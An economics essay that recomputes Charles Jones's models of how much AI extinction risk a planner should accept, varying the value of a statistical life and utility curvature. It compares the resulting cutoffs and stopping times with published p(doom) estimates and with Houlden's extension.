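Jones's own arithmetic suggests spreading the 180 evenly across the years, although discounting could give a higher number. To value life ten years from now, he lowers the VSL from $10 million to $7.5 million, because 30 of the 40 years remain, and applies the discount separately. Readers who take the cutoff from one paper and the recommended spending from the other are therefore combining two different values of life.

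He also runs a Monte Carlo exercise, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. The value of remaining life varies evenly between 90 and 270 years of consumption. This corresponds to VSLs of about $5 million to $15 million and, if spread evenly over 40 years, to a v between 2.25 and 6.75. The other inputs vary too, including the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it. Across 10 million runs, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. With the other inputs fixed at their baseline values, it is 8.3% for a VSL of $5 million, 15.8% for $10 million and 20.2% for $15 million.

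Jones includes the low values for people who think that existing estimates overstate the VSL. He justifies the high ones partly by the benefits AI might bring, such as longer lives. That makes sense when deciding how much to spend on protecting a future with AI. It would be a mistake when calculating the extinction cutoff, because v there describes life today and any extra years from AI belong on the other side of the comparison. A better reason to go above 180 is that DOT's official VSL for 2023 equals about 236 years of consumption.

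### A working grid

The values 2, 3, 4.5, 6, 9 and 12 cover the range that the evidence can support, and a little more. Each is a third or a half larger than the one before. Roughly equal ratios suit this problem because, for γ of 2 or 3, the cutoff moves almost in inverse proportion to v. With consumption of $56,000, each value requires the following VSL in 2023 dollars:

| v | VSL if all 40 years count equally | VSL if years are discounted at 3% |
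|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.5m | $2.6m |
| 3 | $6.7m | $3.9m |
| 4.5 | $10.1m | $5.8m |
| 6 | $13.4m | $7.8m |
| 9 | $20.2m | $11.6m |
| 12 | $26.9m | $15.5m |

The best-supported values are 4.5 and 6. Without discounting, the pooled American studies give 4.0 to 4.2, EPA's VSL gives 5.0, and DOT's gives 5.9. With Jones's 1% discount rate, the pooled studies give about 5 and EPA's VSL gives 6.1. The choice between 4.5 and 6 depends largely on whether one trusts the newer studies or the official practice of raising an older estimate in line with incomes.

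A value of 3 is also easy to defend, because it is close to what the trim-and-fill correction implies and to the bottom of the OECD's American range. A value of 2 requires a VSL of about $4.5 million even without discounting, which is below the ranges of both the OECD and Newbold and colleagues. A large correction for publication bias could bring the VSL that low, and the most drastic corrections would push it lower. Cutting the OECD's American figure by 80% would reduce v to 0.8. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's reason for doubting any value below 1, which is that people would surely give up a year's consumption to be alive to enjoy it.

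At the upper end, 9 is plausible for someone who accepts the official VSLs and discounts. DOT's VSL gives 8.4 at HHS's 3% discount rate if the value of a life-year grows with incomes, and HHS's high estimate gives 8.8 without discounting.

A value of 12 is harder to defend than 2 or any of the other values, because it requires a VSL above the official central values. Even DOT's VSL, discounted at the full 3%, gives only 10.2. HHS's high estimate gives about 12.6 if years are discounted at 3% and the value of a life-year grows with incomes. But most of the pooled studies point to VSLs below the official ones, and correcting for publication bias usually lowers them further.

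## Recomputing the threshold for a one-time gamble

When γ is 2 and AI raises growth to 10% a year, lowering the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 4.5 raises the extinction cutoff from 4.9% to 6.3%, which would change few decisions. But the cutoff is 11.8% if a year of life is worth 2 years of consumption and 2.6% if it is worth 12, and several well-known estimates of the risk from AI fall between those two cutoffs.

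The other parameters in the table are Jones's baseline values, with g0 and r both at 2% and no gain in life expectancy. Jones published cutoffs only for v = 6, so the other cutoffs are new calculations from his formulas.

| v | Unlimited, γ = 2 | Unlimited, γ = 3 | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 10% growth, γ = 1.5 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 10% growth, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 6.7% | 57% | 22.2% | 11.8% | 4.9% |
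| 3 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 50% | 17.2% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | 42% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 7.1% | 2.6% | 36% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 1.8% | 29% | 7.3% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 24% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

Logarithmic utility has no column for unlimited consumption, where the cutoff is 100% at every v.

The figure of 6.3% for v = 4.5, γ = 2 and 10% growth takes four steps:

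1. The ceiling on wellbeing is v + 1/(γ−1) = 4.5 + 1 = 5.5, so people today fall short of it by 1.
2. Without AI, the average shortfall is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.02) = 1/2, which makes average wellbeing 5.
3. With AI, the average shortfall is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10) = 1/6, which makes average wellbeing 5.33.
4. The cutoff is 1 − 5/5.33 = 6.25%.

If consumption becomes unlimited, the shortfall in step 3 is zero and the cutoff is 1 − 5/5.5, or 9.1%.

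The best-supported values of v are 4.5 and 6. Raising v from 4.5 to 6 lowers the cutoff by 14% with logarithmic utility and by 20% to 23% in the other columns.

### Curvature against the value of life

In the simplest gamble, where consumption stays at today's level without AI, the cutoff is 1/(1 + (γ−1)v). It depends only on the product (γ−1)v, so raising γ from 2 to 3 has the same effect as doubling v. A planner with γ = 3 and v = 6 would accept an extinction risk of up to 7.7%, as would a planner with γ = 2 and v = 12.

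This equivalence no longer holds with ordinary growth, which closes the gap to the ceiling faster when γ is higher, while a higher v has no such effect. With unlimited consumption, doubling v from 6 to 12 lowers the γ = 2 cutoff from 7.1% to 3.8%, while raising γ to 3 with v still at 6 lowers it to 2.6%. With γ at 2, a year of life would have to be worth 18.5 years of consumption to bring the cutoff down to 2.6%, which implies a VSL of about $41 million over 40 years at $56,000 a year.

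Varying v within the table's range does not make up for the difference between logarithmic utility and γ = 2. With 10% growth, the highest cutoff for γ = 2 is 11.8%, and the lowest for logarithmic utility is 24%. So a planner with logarithmic utility and the highest v would accept about twice the risk that a planner with γ = 2 and the lowest v would accept. The highest cutoff for γ = 1.5, 22.2%, is also below the lowest for logarithmic utility, but only slightly.

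The columns for γ = 2 and γ = 3 do overlap. A planner with γ = 3 who values a year of life at 2 years of consumption has the same 4.9% cutoff as a planner with γ = 2 who values it at 6 years. So among people who agree that wellbeing has a ceiling not far above present life, disagreement about the value of life can matter as much as disagreement about curvature.

As v rises from 2 to 12, the cutoff for 10% growth falls by a factor of 2.4 with logarithmic utility, 4.5 when γ is 2 and 5.1 when γ is 3.

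### A value of life in the hundreds

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives much lower cutoffs because of the value it places on life. With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and growth rising from 1.75% to 30% a year, its planner accepts a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives this as 0.0028% because of a stray percent sign.) With the same growth and discount rates and v = 6, Jones's formula gives about 16%.

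The paper sets wellbeing at zero where consumption is just enough for survival, instead of using the VSL, so v depends on how far above subsistence people live. The published cutoffs fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would result from measuring annual consumption in dollars and setting subsistence at one dollar a year. For γ = 1.5, v is then 2 × (√47,000 − 1), or about 430 years of consumption for each year of life, which corresponds to a VSL of nearly $1 billion.

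For γ = 2, the same starting point gives a v of about 47,000 and a cutoff of about 0.001%. For logarithmic utility, v is about 11, which is within the range in the table, and the cutoff is 45%.

The paper concludes that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. For a one-time risk, that conclusion depends on a value of life far above any in the VSL literature. The paper's argument for spending more on AI safety is less affected by this problem, because its willingness-to-pay calculations use logarithmic utility.

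### What the evidence on curvature allows

Since γ changes the cutoff so much, good estimates of γ would narrow the range of cutoffs in the table more than better estimates of v. The recent evidence does not establish a single value.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, combined 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from the relation between people's consumption and the returns on assets. After correcting for publication bias, they found a mean risk aversion of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that economists systematically choose higher values for their models than they estimate from data.

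A mean γ of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility and, with v = 6, gives a cutoff of 36% for 10% growth. The finance range gives cutoffs from 4.9% at γ = 2 to 0.3% at γ = 7. This evidence is therefore consistent with every column in the table, but it contradicts the claim that γ is known to be at least 2 and weakens any case for γ = 3 that relies on what economists usually assume.

These studies may also not measure the right thing. In Jones's function, γ describes both how much people dislike gambles and how much they dislike having more consumption in some years than in others. Elminejad and colleagues used only studies that separate the two, and reported the dislike of gambles. The gamble on AI involves both, since the planner chooses between lotteries whose prizes are decades of rising consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly warns that nobody knows how people's willingness to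 shift consumption over time relates to their caution about existential risk.

How the VSL changes with income is also evidence about γ and v. The dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v percent and u′(c) falls by γ percent, so the dollar value rises by about γ + 1/v percent. With γ = 2 and v = 6, that is 2.2%, well above both the 1% that HHS assumes and Newbold and colleagues' main estimates, which are all below 0.4%. If γ = 2, no value of v brings the increase down to 1%, because 1/v only adds to γ.

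If HHS's assumption is right and v is 6, γ is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Wellbeing then has no ceiling, and the cutoff for 10% growth is 80%. If the response is as weak as Newbold and colleagues found, γ is lower still, and 10% growth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

It would be rash to accept an 80% risk of extinction on this basis. Errors in the income data would weaken the measured link between income and the VSL, and the studies compare people whose incomes differ by modest amounts, whereas the gamble on AI involves consumption tens or hundreds of times higher than today's. Curvature might be near 1 at today's incomes and much greater at those levels. The evidence still counts against the common defence of low cutoffs that a γ of 2 or 3 describes how people actually behave. A better defence is that wellbeing probably has some limit, though that isn't enough to determine γ.

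### Running the formula backwards

Instead of choosing v and calculating the acceptable risk, one can start with a risk and find the highest v at which taking it would still be worthwhile. Setting the cutoff for unlimited consumption equal to a risk p and solving for v gives

v = (1/(γp) − 1) / (γ − 1)

when ordinary growth and the discount rate are equal, as they are in Jones's baseline. For a 10% risk and γ = 2, this is (1/0.2 − 1)/1, or 4. The same rearrangement works for 10% growth, with a longer formula.

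| Risk | Unlimited, γ = 1.5 | Unlimited, γ = 2 | Unlimited, γ = 3 | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 10% growth, γ = 1.5 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 10% growth, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.7 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 75 | 13.8 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 11.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 35 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 15 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each unit of v corresponds to a VSL of $2.24 million, which is 40 years at $56,000. Someone with γ = 2 who would accept a 10% risk for 10% growth must therefore believe that the VSL is at most $5.6 million. That is below the ranges that the OECD and Newbold et al. give for the United States.

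If AI brought unlimited consumption immediately, the same person could accept a 10% risk with a VSL of up to $9.0 million. The pooled American studies have central values of $8.9 million and $9.4 million in 2023 dollars, both close to that limit. A planner who uses those studies can't decide whether to accept a 10% risk without first estimating how quickly AI would make people rich.

A 5% risk for 10% growth is an even closer call. With γ = 2, it is acceptable only if the VSL is below about $13.1 million. The pooled studies and EPA's figure are well below that limit, while DOT's 2023 value, $13.2 million, is slightly above it.

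A 20% risk is hard to defend with γ = 2. A planner would accept it for 10% growth only if the VSL were no more than $1.9 million, and for unlimited consumption only if it were no more than $3.4 million. With γ = 1.5, the limits are $5.3 million and $10.5 million. With logarithmic utility and 10% growth, the planner would accept the 20% risk even if the VSL were $33 million.

### Why a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption

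Some entries in that table are below 1. Rosen's argument rules out such values for an average person, because someone who would otherwise die loses nothing extra by giving up a whole year's consumption to stay alive.

Suppose that each dollar does at least as much good as the next one. Then a year's consumption adds at least u′(c) × c to wellbeing, which is what it would add if every dollar did only as much good as the last. If a year of life with no consumption is no worse than death, the whole year must also be worth at least u′(c) × c. Dividing the year's value by u′(c) × c gives v, so v ≥ 1.

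Jones's own utility function does not meet the second condition. When γ is 1 or more, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so extremely poor lives count as worse than death, and v is below 1 for people who are poor enough. The equations therefore don't guarantee the bound of 1, which is a judgment about people with average consumption.

This bound is generous, though. With γ = 2 and v = 1, wellbeing equals 2 − 1/c, which is zero when consumption is half the American average. An American who consumed less than $28,000 a year would then be better off dead. Few people would accept that, so the true value of v for the average person is probably well above 1.

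The bound limits the risk a planner could accept even if the VSL were far lower than economists think. At v = 1, the cutoff for the simplest gamble is 1/γ, and the factor for ordinary growth in Jones's baseline is also 1/γ. Multiplying them gives a cutoff for unlimited consumption of at most 1/γ², which is 25% for γ = 2 and 11% for γ = 3. For 10% growth, the limits are 18% and 8%.

These caps also depend on the discount rate. A very impatient planner gives little weight to the growth that would happen without AI, so the caps for unlimited consumption rise towards 50% and 33%. At the baseline discount rate, someone would accept a 50% risk of extinction for unlimited consumption only if their γ were below about 1.41, however little they value a year of life.

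### Comparing the cutoffs with estimates of the risk

Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, often called p(doom), run from almost 0% to almost 100%. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use the term for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control. Jones's formula applies only to extinction or equally bad outcomes.

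A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organizers of a public event at Harvard University put a similar question to their audience, who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The two medians differ about tenfold, whereas moving v across its range changes the γ = 2 cutoff by a factor of 4.5.

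The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, has more recent figures for the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. Most such catastrophes would presumably leave survivors, so the chance of extinction should be lower. The rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, is the closer match to Jones's 10% growth. The difference between the two forecasts, about 8 percentage points, is a rough guide to the risk a planner would add by choosing rapid progress over slow.

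Several people who work on AI have recently estimated the chance of extinction itself. An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving (2026), former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, but says he is not claiming precision.

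*The Economics of p(doom)* lists two lower estimates. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, put the risk at 0.38%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and attribute about 3 percentage points of that to AI.

The next table applies the cutoffs for 10% growth to these estimates. "Accept" and "reject" mean that the answer is the same for every v from 2 to 12.

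| Estimate | Risk | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Metaculus | 3% | accept | accept | accept if v is below 10.3 | accept if v is below 3.6 |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | accept | accept | accept if v is below 5.8 | reject |
| Expert panel in 2026, rapid progress | 10% | accept | accept if v is below 6.2 | accept if v is below 2.5 | reject |
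| AI researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2% | accept | accept if v is below 3.3 | reject | reject |
| Irving | 50% | accept if v is below 3 | reject | reject | reject |

The value of life, v, changes the verdict in 7 of the 24 cases, but in most of those the verdict changes only when v is far from the best-supported values. Moving from v = 4.5 to v = 6 changes the verdict in only one case, a 5% risk with γ = 2, where the planner would go ahead at 4.5 but narrowly refuse at 6.

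If γ is 2 or more, none of the values in the table would make a 16% or 50% risk acceptable for 10% growth. The risk of roughly 20% that Scribner reports as Elon Musk's estimate would also be unacceptable. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%. If γ is 2, only the bottom of that range could be acceptable, and only to somebody with a very low v. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

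In his spending paper, Jones assumes a baseline risk of 1% over the next decade or so, before any spending to reduce it. Growth of 10% would justify that risk everywhere in the first table except at γ = 3 and v = 12, where the cutoff is 0.97%. For readers who accept his baseline, the debate about the VSL therefore matters little to whether they should adopt AI, but it still greatly affects how much they should spend to make AI safer.

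A planner who trusts all respondents to the 2023 survey equally should use the mean answer of 16.2% rather than the median, because expected welfare falls in direct proportion to the probability of extinction. For example, a planner who thinks that answers of 0% and 20% are equally likely to be right faces a 10% risk. With γ = 2, the gamble is clearly unacceptable at the mean, whereas the verdict at the median depends on the value of life. The median is the better choice only for someone who has reason to distrust the highest answers.

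Low estimates of the risk do not automatically support going ahead either, because people who give them often expect less from AI. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, partly because nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself without human help. If he is right about that, growth of 10% a year is also less likely. If AI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, the cutoff for γ = 2 and v = 6 would be 1.5% instead of 4.9%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would still be below the cutoff, but Metaculus's 3% would not.

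Some surveys of AI researchers don't give a number to compare with the cutoff. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. When asked what worried them most about AI, they did not generally name extinction. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, which is above many of the cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3, and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

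*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could hold this view without believing that the risk is above the cutoff. Jones's one-time gamble offers a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones notes that if safety research can lower the risk, it may be best to wait until the risk can go no lower before comparing it with the cutoff. A planner might therefore delay an AI with a 3% risk even when the cutoff is 5%.

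## Recomputing how long to run a risky AI

Jones also has a simpler model than the one-time gamble. In it, the planner can run AI for some years, let people get richer, and switch it off before the total risk grows too large. This model produced the one-in-three gamble that surprised him and the result, which SIEPR repeated, that a planner with logarithmic utility would never run AI if it were twice as dangerous. Both results assume that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, and both change a great deal at other plausible values.

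### The rule for stopping

Using AI raises consumption at an annual rate g and carries an annual extinction hazard h. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). For example, with a 1% annual hazard, the risk of extinction over 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or 33%. This is less than 40% because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived until then.

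Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year. T therefore measures how intensively people use AI, which Markus’ Academy, a Princeton lecture series where Jones presented the model in 2023, suggests thinking of as years of use. With today's consumption set to 1, the planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−hT) × u(e^(gT))

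Running AI slightly longer costs h × u(c) in expected wellbeing, because everyone might die, and adds g × c × u′(c), because survivors will be richer. The planner continues as long as the gain exceeds the cost. Setting the two equal and dividing by u′(c) × c gives the stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/h

Here v(c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption c*. When γ is 1 or more, this value rises as people get richer, so at some point another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

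The condition for starting is the same comparison made at today's consumption:

h < g/v

With v = 6 and growth of 10%, the planner starts using AI only if the hazard is below 1.67% a year. At a hazard of 1%, the first year of AI use adds 10% to consumption, while the extinction risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of a year's consumption. A hazard of 2% raises that loss to 12%, so the planner never starts.

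Population size doesn't affect either rule, as in the one-time gamble, and here the discount rate doesn't either. Curvature doesn't affect the starting condition, although it matters more than anything else for the one-time cutoff. Planners with γ = 1 and γ = 3 who agree about v will therefore agree on whether to start and disagree only about when to stop.

### Jones's results

With logarithmic utility, v(c) is v + log c. The stopping rule then gives log c* = g/h − v, and dividing by the growth rate gives the running time:

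T* = 1/h − v/g

At h = 1%, this is 100 − 60, or 40 years. With γ = 2, v(c) is (v + 1)c − 1, so c* is (g/h + 1)/(v + 1). That is 11/7, or 1.57 times today's consumption, which takes 4.5 years to reach at 10% a year. Jones reports these results for v = 6 and g = 10%:

| Curvature γ | Consumption at h = 1% | Years of AI use at h = 1% | Total extinction risk at h = 1% | Years of AI use at h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
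| 1 (logarithmic) | 54.6 times today's | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

A 55-fold rise in consumption is far larger than the growth in American GDP per person since 1870, which is about 18-fold, and similar to the gap in living standards between the United States and the least developed countries, which is around 50-fold. Jones describes the hazards of 1% and 2% as "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate how the model works. He stresses how sensitive the results are to the hazard and to curvature, but keeps v at 6.

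### What happens at other values of life

The results for other values of v are new calculations using Jones's formulas. Each entry shows the years of AI use and the total risk of extinction at 10% growth.

| v | γ = 1, h = 1% | γ = 1, h = 2% | γ = 2, h = 1% | γ = 2, h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 years, 55% | 30 years, 45% | 13.0 years, 12.2% | 6.9 years, 12.9% |
| 3 | 70 years, 50% | 20 years, 33% | 10.1 years, 9.6% | 4.1 years, 7.8% |
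| 4.5 | 55 years, 42% | 5 years, 10% | 6.9 years, 6.7% | 0.9 years, 1.7% |
| 6 | 40 years, 33% | never | 4.5 years, 4.4% | never |
| 8 | 20 years, 18% | never | 2.0 years, 2.0% | never |
| 9 | 10 years, 10% | never | 1.0 years, 0.9% | never |
| 12 | never | never | never | never |

The accepted one-in-three chance of extinction therefore depends on setting v to 6. With logarithmic utility and a 1% hazard, the planner accepts an even chance of extinction if v is 3, and refuses to use AI at all once v reaches 10.

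The advice never to use AI at a 2% hazard is more fragile, because it holds only if v is at least 5, which corresponds to a VSL of $11.2 million. DOT's figure for 2023 is above this threshold, and EPA's is almost equal to it. The pooled American studies give values below it, at which a planner with logarithmic utility would run AI for 8 to 10 years, at a total risk of 15% to 18%. Jones's own later inputs imply a v of about 4.5, which is also low enough to reverse the advice.

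With γ = 2, the total risk also depends heavily on v but is much lower. At a 1% hazard, it falls from 9.6% when v is 3 to 2.0% when v is 8. A planner with this γ who puts v at 4.5 or more would accept a total risk of at most 7% at either hazard.

### Why the answers move so abruptly

The running time falls continuously to zero as the hazard rises. With logarithmic utility and v = 6, it is 40 years at a hazard of 1%, 20 years at 1.25%, about 7 years at 1.5% and zero at 1.67%. Jones's table makes the fall look abrupt because it shows only one hazard on each side of 1.67%.

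Still, the running time changes much faster with v than the one-time cutoff does. The planner finds the cutoff by taking the benefits of AI as fixed and asking what risk would cancel them out. Any benefit justifies some risk, so the cutoff shrinks as v rises but never reaches zero. In the stopping model, the planner takes the hazard as fixed and chooses how long to run the AI. With logarithmic utility, the running time depends on the difference between g/h and v. When the two are close, a small change in v is a large share of that difference. At a 1% hazard, raising v by 10% shortens the running time from 40 years to 34 if v starts at 6, and from 10 years to 1 if v starts at 9.

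With logarithmic utility and 10% growth, raising v from 3 to 9 lowers the one-time cutoff from 50% to 29%. In the stopping model with a 1% hazard, the same change lowers the total risk further, from 50% to 10%.

The curvature of utility determines how much an error in v changes the time at which the planner stops running AI. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to rise 2.7-fold to raise the value of a year of life by one unit, which takes 10 years at 10% growth. If v is one unit too low, the planner therefore runs AI for 10 years too long. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life rises almost in proportion to consumption, so the planner stops much sooner and an error in v changes the stopping time by fewer years.

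In an extreme case, the VSL rises in proportion to income, as HHS assumes. If v is 6 today, a year of life then stays worth 6 years of consumption however rich people become, so a planner who starts running the AI would never have a reason to stop. At a hazard of 1%, the planner would run it forever, even though extinction would eventually be almost certain, and at 2% the planner would never start.

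The planner's expected gains are also small in many of these cases. With logarithmic utility, v = 6 and a 1% hazard, average wellbeing is 6 without AI. After 40 years of AI use it is 10 if people survive, but the chance of survival is 67%, so expected wellbeing is 6.7. The planner accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction for this 12% rise. At v = 4.5 and a 2% hazard, five years of AI use bring a 10% risk of extinction and raise expected wellbeing by only 0.5%. Planners this close to indifferent can make very different choices because of a small difference in v.

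Mistakes can do more harm than that. Suppose a planner believes v is 6 and runs AI for 40 years at a 1% hazard, but the true value is 9. Expected wellbeing is then about 3% lower than if nobody had ever used AI.

Making AI safer can also increase the total risk that a planner accepts. With logarithmic utility and v = 6, halving the annual hazard from 1% to 0.5% lengthens the running time from 40 years to 140 and raises the total risk from 33% to 50%. As the hazard approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%. The 140-year figure again relies on guesses about extreme wealth, since consumption would rise about 1.2 million-fold. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the hazard.

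### Houlden's extension with ordinary growth

Jones assumes that consumption stops growing once people switch AI off. Houlden instead assumes that it grows 2% a year whenever AI is not running, and models both the growth and the danger over time. With 10% growth during AI use and γ = 1.01, which is close to logarithmic utility, the planner runs AI for 15 years instead of 37.

The logarithmic case shows why. An extra year of AI now adds only g − g0, or 8 percentage points of growth, because consumption would have grown by 2% anyway. Extinction also destroys more, because people who switched AI off would have kept getting richer. Their average future wellbeing is v(c) + g0/r instead of v(c). The stopping rule becomes

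v(c*) = (g − g0)/h − g0/r

With a 1% hazard and a 5% discount rate, the right-hand side is 8 − 0.4 = 7.6, so a planner who starts from v = 6 runs AI for 16 years. Setting γ = 1.01 gives 15 years, which is Houlden's figure.

If g0 is zero, the rule goes back to v(c*) = g/h, so Jones's assumption that everything happens at once makes no difference to the running time. In Houlden's version, ordinary growth shortens the running time and makes the discount rate matter again. At Jones's baseline discount rate of 2%, the running time is 10 years and the total risk is 10%. At 1%, the planner never starts running the AI.

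Curvature now affects the decision to start as well. The planner starts only if

h × [v × (1 + (γ−1)g0/r) + g0/r] < g − g0

For γ = 2, v = 6, a 1% hazard and a 5% discount rate, the left side is 8.8% and the right side is 8%, so the planner leaves AI off. Houlden likewise finds that a planner who would otherwise have run AI for a few years may never start it because of ordinary growth.

With a discount rate of 2%, AI is worth starting only if v is below these limits:

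| Curvature and hazard | No growth without AI | 2% growth without AI |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, h = 1% | 10 | 7 |
| γ = 2, h = 1% | 10 | 3.5 |
| γ = 3, h = 1% | 10 | 2.3 |
| γ = 1, h = 2% | 5 | 3 |
| γ = 2, h = 2% | 5 | 1.5 |
| γ = 3, h = 2% | 5 | 1 |

Lowering v from 6 to 4.5 is therefore no longer enough to make AI worth using at a 2% hazard. At a 1% hazard, a planner with logarithmic utility and v = 4.5 would still run it for 25 years at a total risk of 22%, but a planner with γ = 2 would not run it at all.

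Houlden calls the overall effect of ordinary growth modest. That is fair when AI raises growth to 30%, since ordinary growth of 2% is then a poor substitute. With logarithmic utility, v = 6, a 1% hazard and a 2% discount rate, including ordinary growth shortens the running time only from 80 years to 70. If AI raises growth to just 10%, the effect is too large to ignore.

Houlden also examines whether to wait before starting. In his example, AI brings 30% growth, and a six-month pause lowers the annual hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. In the best case welfare rises by 3.27%, while in some others it falls by around 0.4%. In August 2025, Houlden corrected a separate calculation of the best pause length after finding that the code had sometimes settled on a suboptimal solution.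 The corrected version recommends pausing in some cases where the original did not.

### What the yearly hazard measures

Some real proposals limit the hazard. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, gives a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month as an example, according to Gan. That is a hazard of 0.12 per year for a single company. In Jones's original model with 10% growth, a planner would accept this hazard only if v were below 0.83, which is less than Rosen's lower bound of one year's consumption. For the planner to accept it with v = 4.5, growth would have to be at least 54% a year, and with v = 6, at least 72%.

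This comparison is harsh on the proposal because Jones's model counts only the growth that occurs while people are using AI, whereas the AI Futures Project envisions a short period of rapid AI progress whose benefits would mostly come afterwards. The one-time cutoff is more appropriate for a planner who expects a brief danger followed by lasting growth.

Gan also separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of developing a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. If Jones's hazard comes entirely from advancing, slowing AI to half speed halves both g and h. The ratio g/h stays the same, so the planner stops at the same level of consumption and accepts the same total risk, but takes twice as long to reach that level. If the hazard comes from time in use, slowing AI reduces growth but not the hazard. Cutting growth from 10% to 5% while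 the hazard stays at 1% lowers g/h from 10 to 5, and a planner with v = 6 would no longer start.

The source of the danger also determines whether stopping helps. Jones assumes that the hazard ends when people switch AI off. If they stop developing stronger models but keep using the ones they have, some danger remains. If all of it remained, halting growth would save no lives, so the planner would have no reason to stop.

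Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object more broadly to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, further development may lead to ways of controlling it, and richer societies may be willing to pay more for safety. They find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. A constant danger from other sources would not change Jones's stopping rule, because it acts like a higher discount rate, and the rule does not depend on the discount rate. But if AI reduced that danger, it would save lives as well as raise consumption, so a high v would strengthen both the case for running AI and the case against it.

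## Adding longer lives to the benefits of AI

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year would probably speed up medical research too. Jones suggests that it might find cures for cancer and heart disease, and he recalculates the extinction cutoff for an AI that halves the mortality rate. With γ = 2, v = 6 and unlimited consumption, the cutoff rises from 7.1% to 30.4%. It also depends much less on the value of a year of life, varying only from 37.5% to 27.9% as v goes from 2 to 12.

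### Separating longer lives from higher consumption

In Jones's baseline, 1% of people die each year whatever their age, so life expectancy is 100 years. If AI halves that rate to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles to 200. The effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m, includes the mortality rate m, so it falls from r0 = 2% without AI to r1 = 1.5% with it.

A planner who expects average wellbeing u values the future at u/r for each person now alive. With unlimited consumption, that comes to ū/r1. Without AI, average wellbeing is (1 − δ0) × ū, where δ0 is the cutoff when mortality doesn't change, so the future is worth (1 − δ0) × ū/r0. The cutoff is one minus the value without AI divided by the value with it, and ū cancels:

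δ* = 1 − (r1/r0) × (1 − δ0) = (1 − r1/r0) + (r1/r0) × δ0

With Jones's rates, r1/r0 is 0.75, so the cutoff is 25% + 0.75 × δ0. The 25% comes from longer lives and does not depend on v, while the rest comes from higher consumption and shrinks as v rises. For v = 6, when γ is 2, the cutoff is 25% + 0.75 × 7.14%, or 30.4%. When γ is 3, it is 25% + 0.75 × 2.56%, or 26.9%. Jones reports the same two figures.

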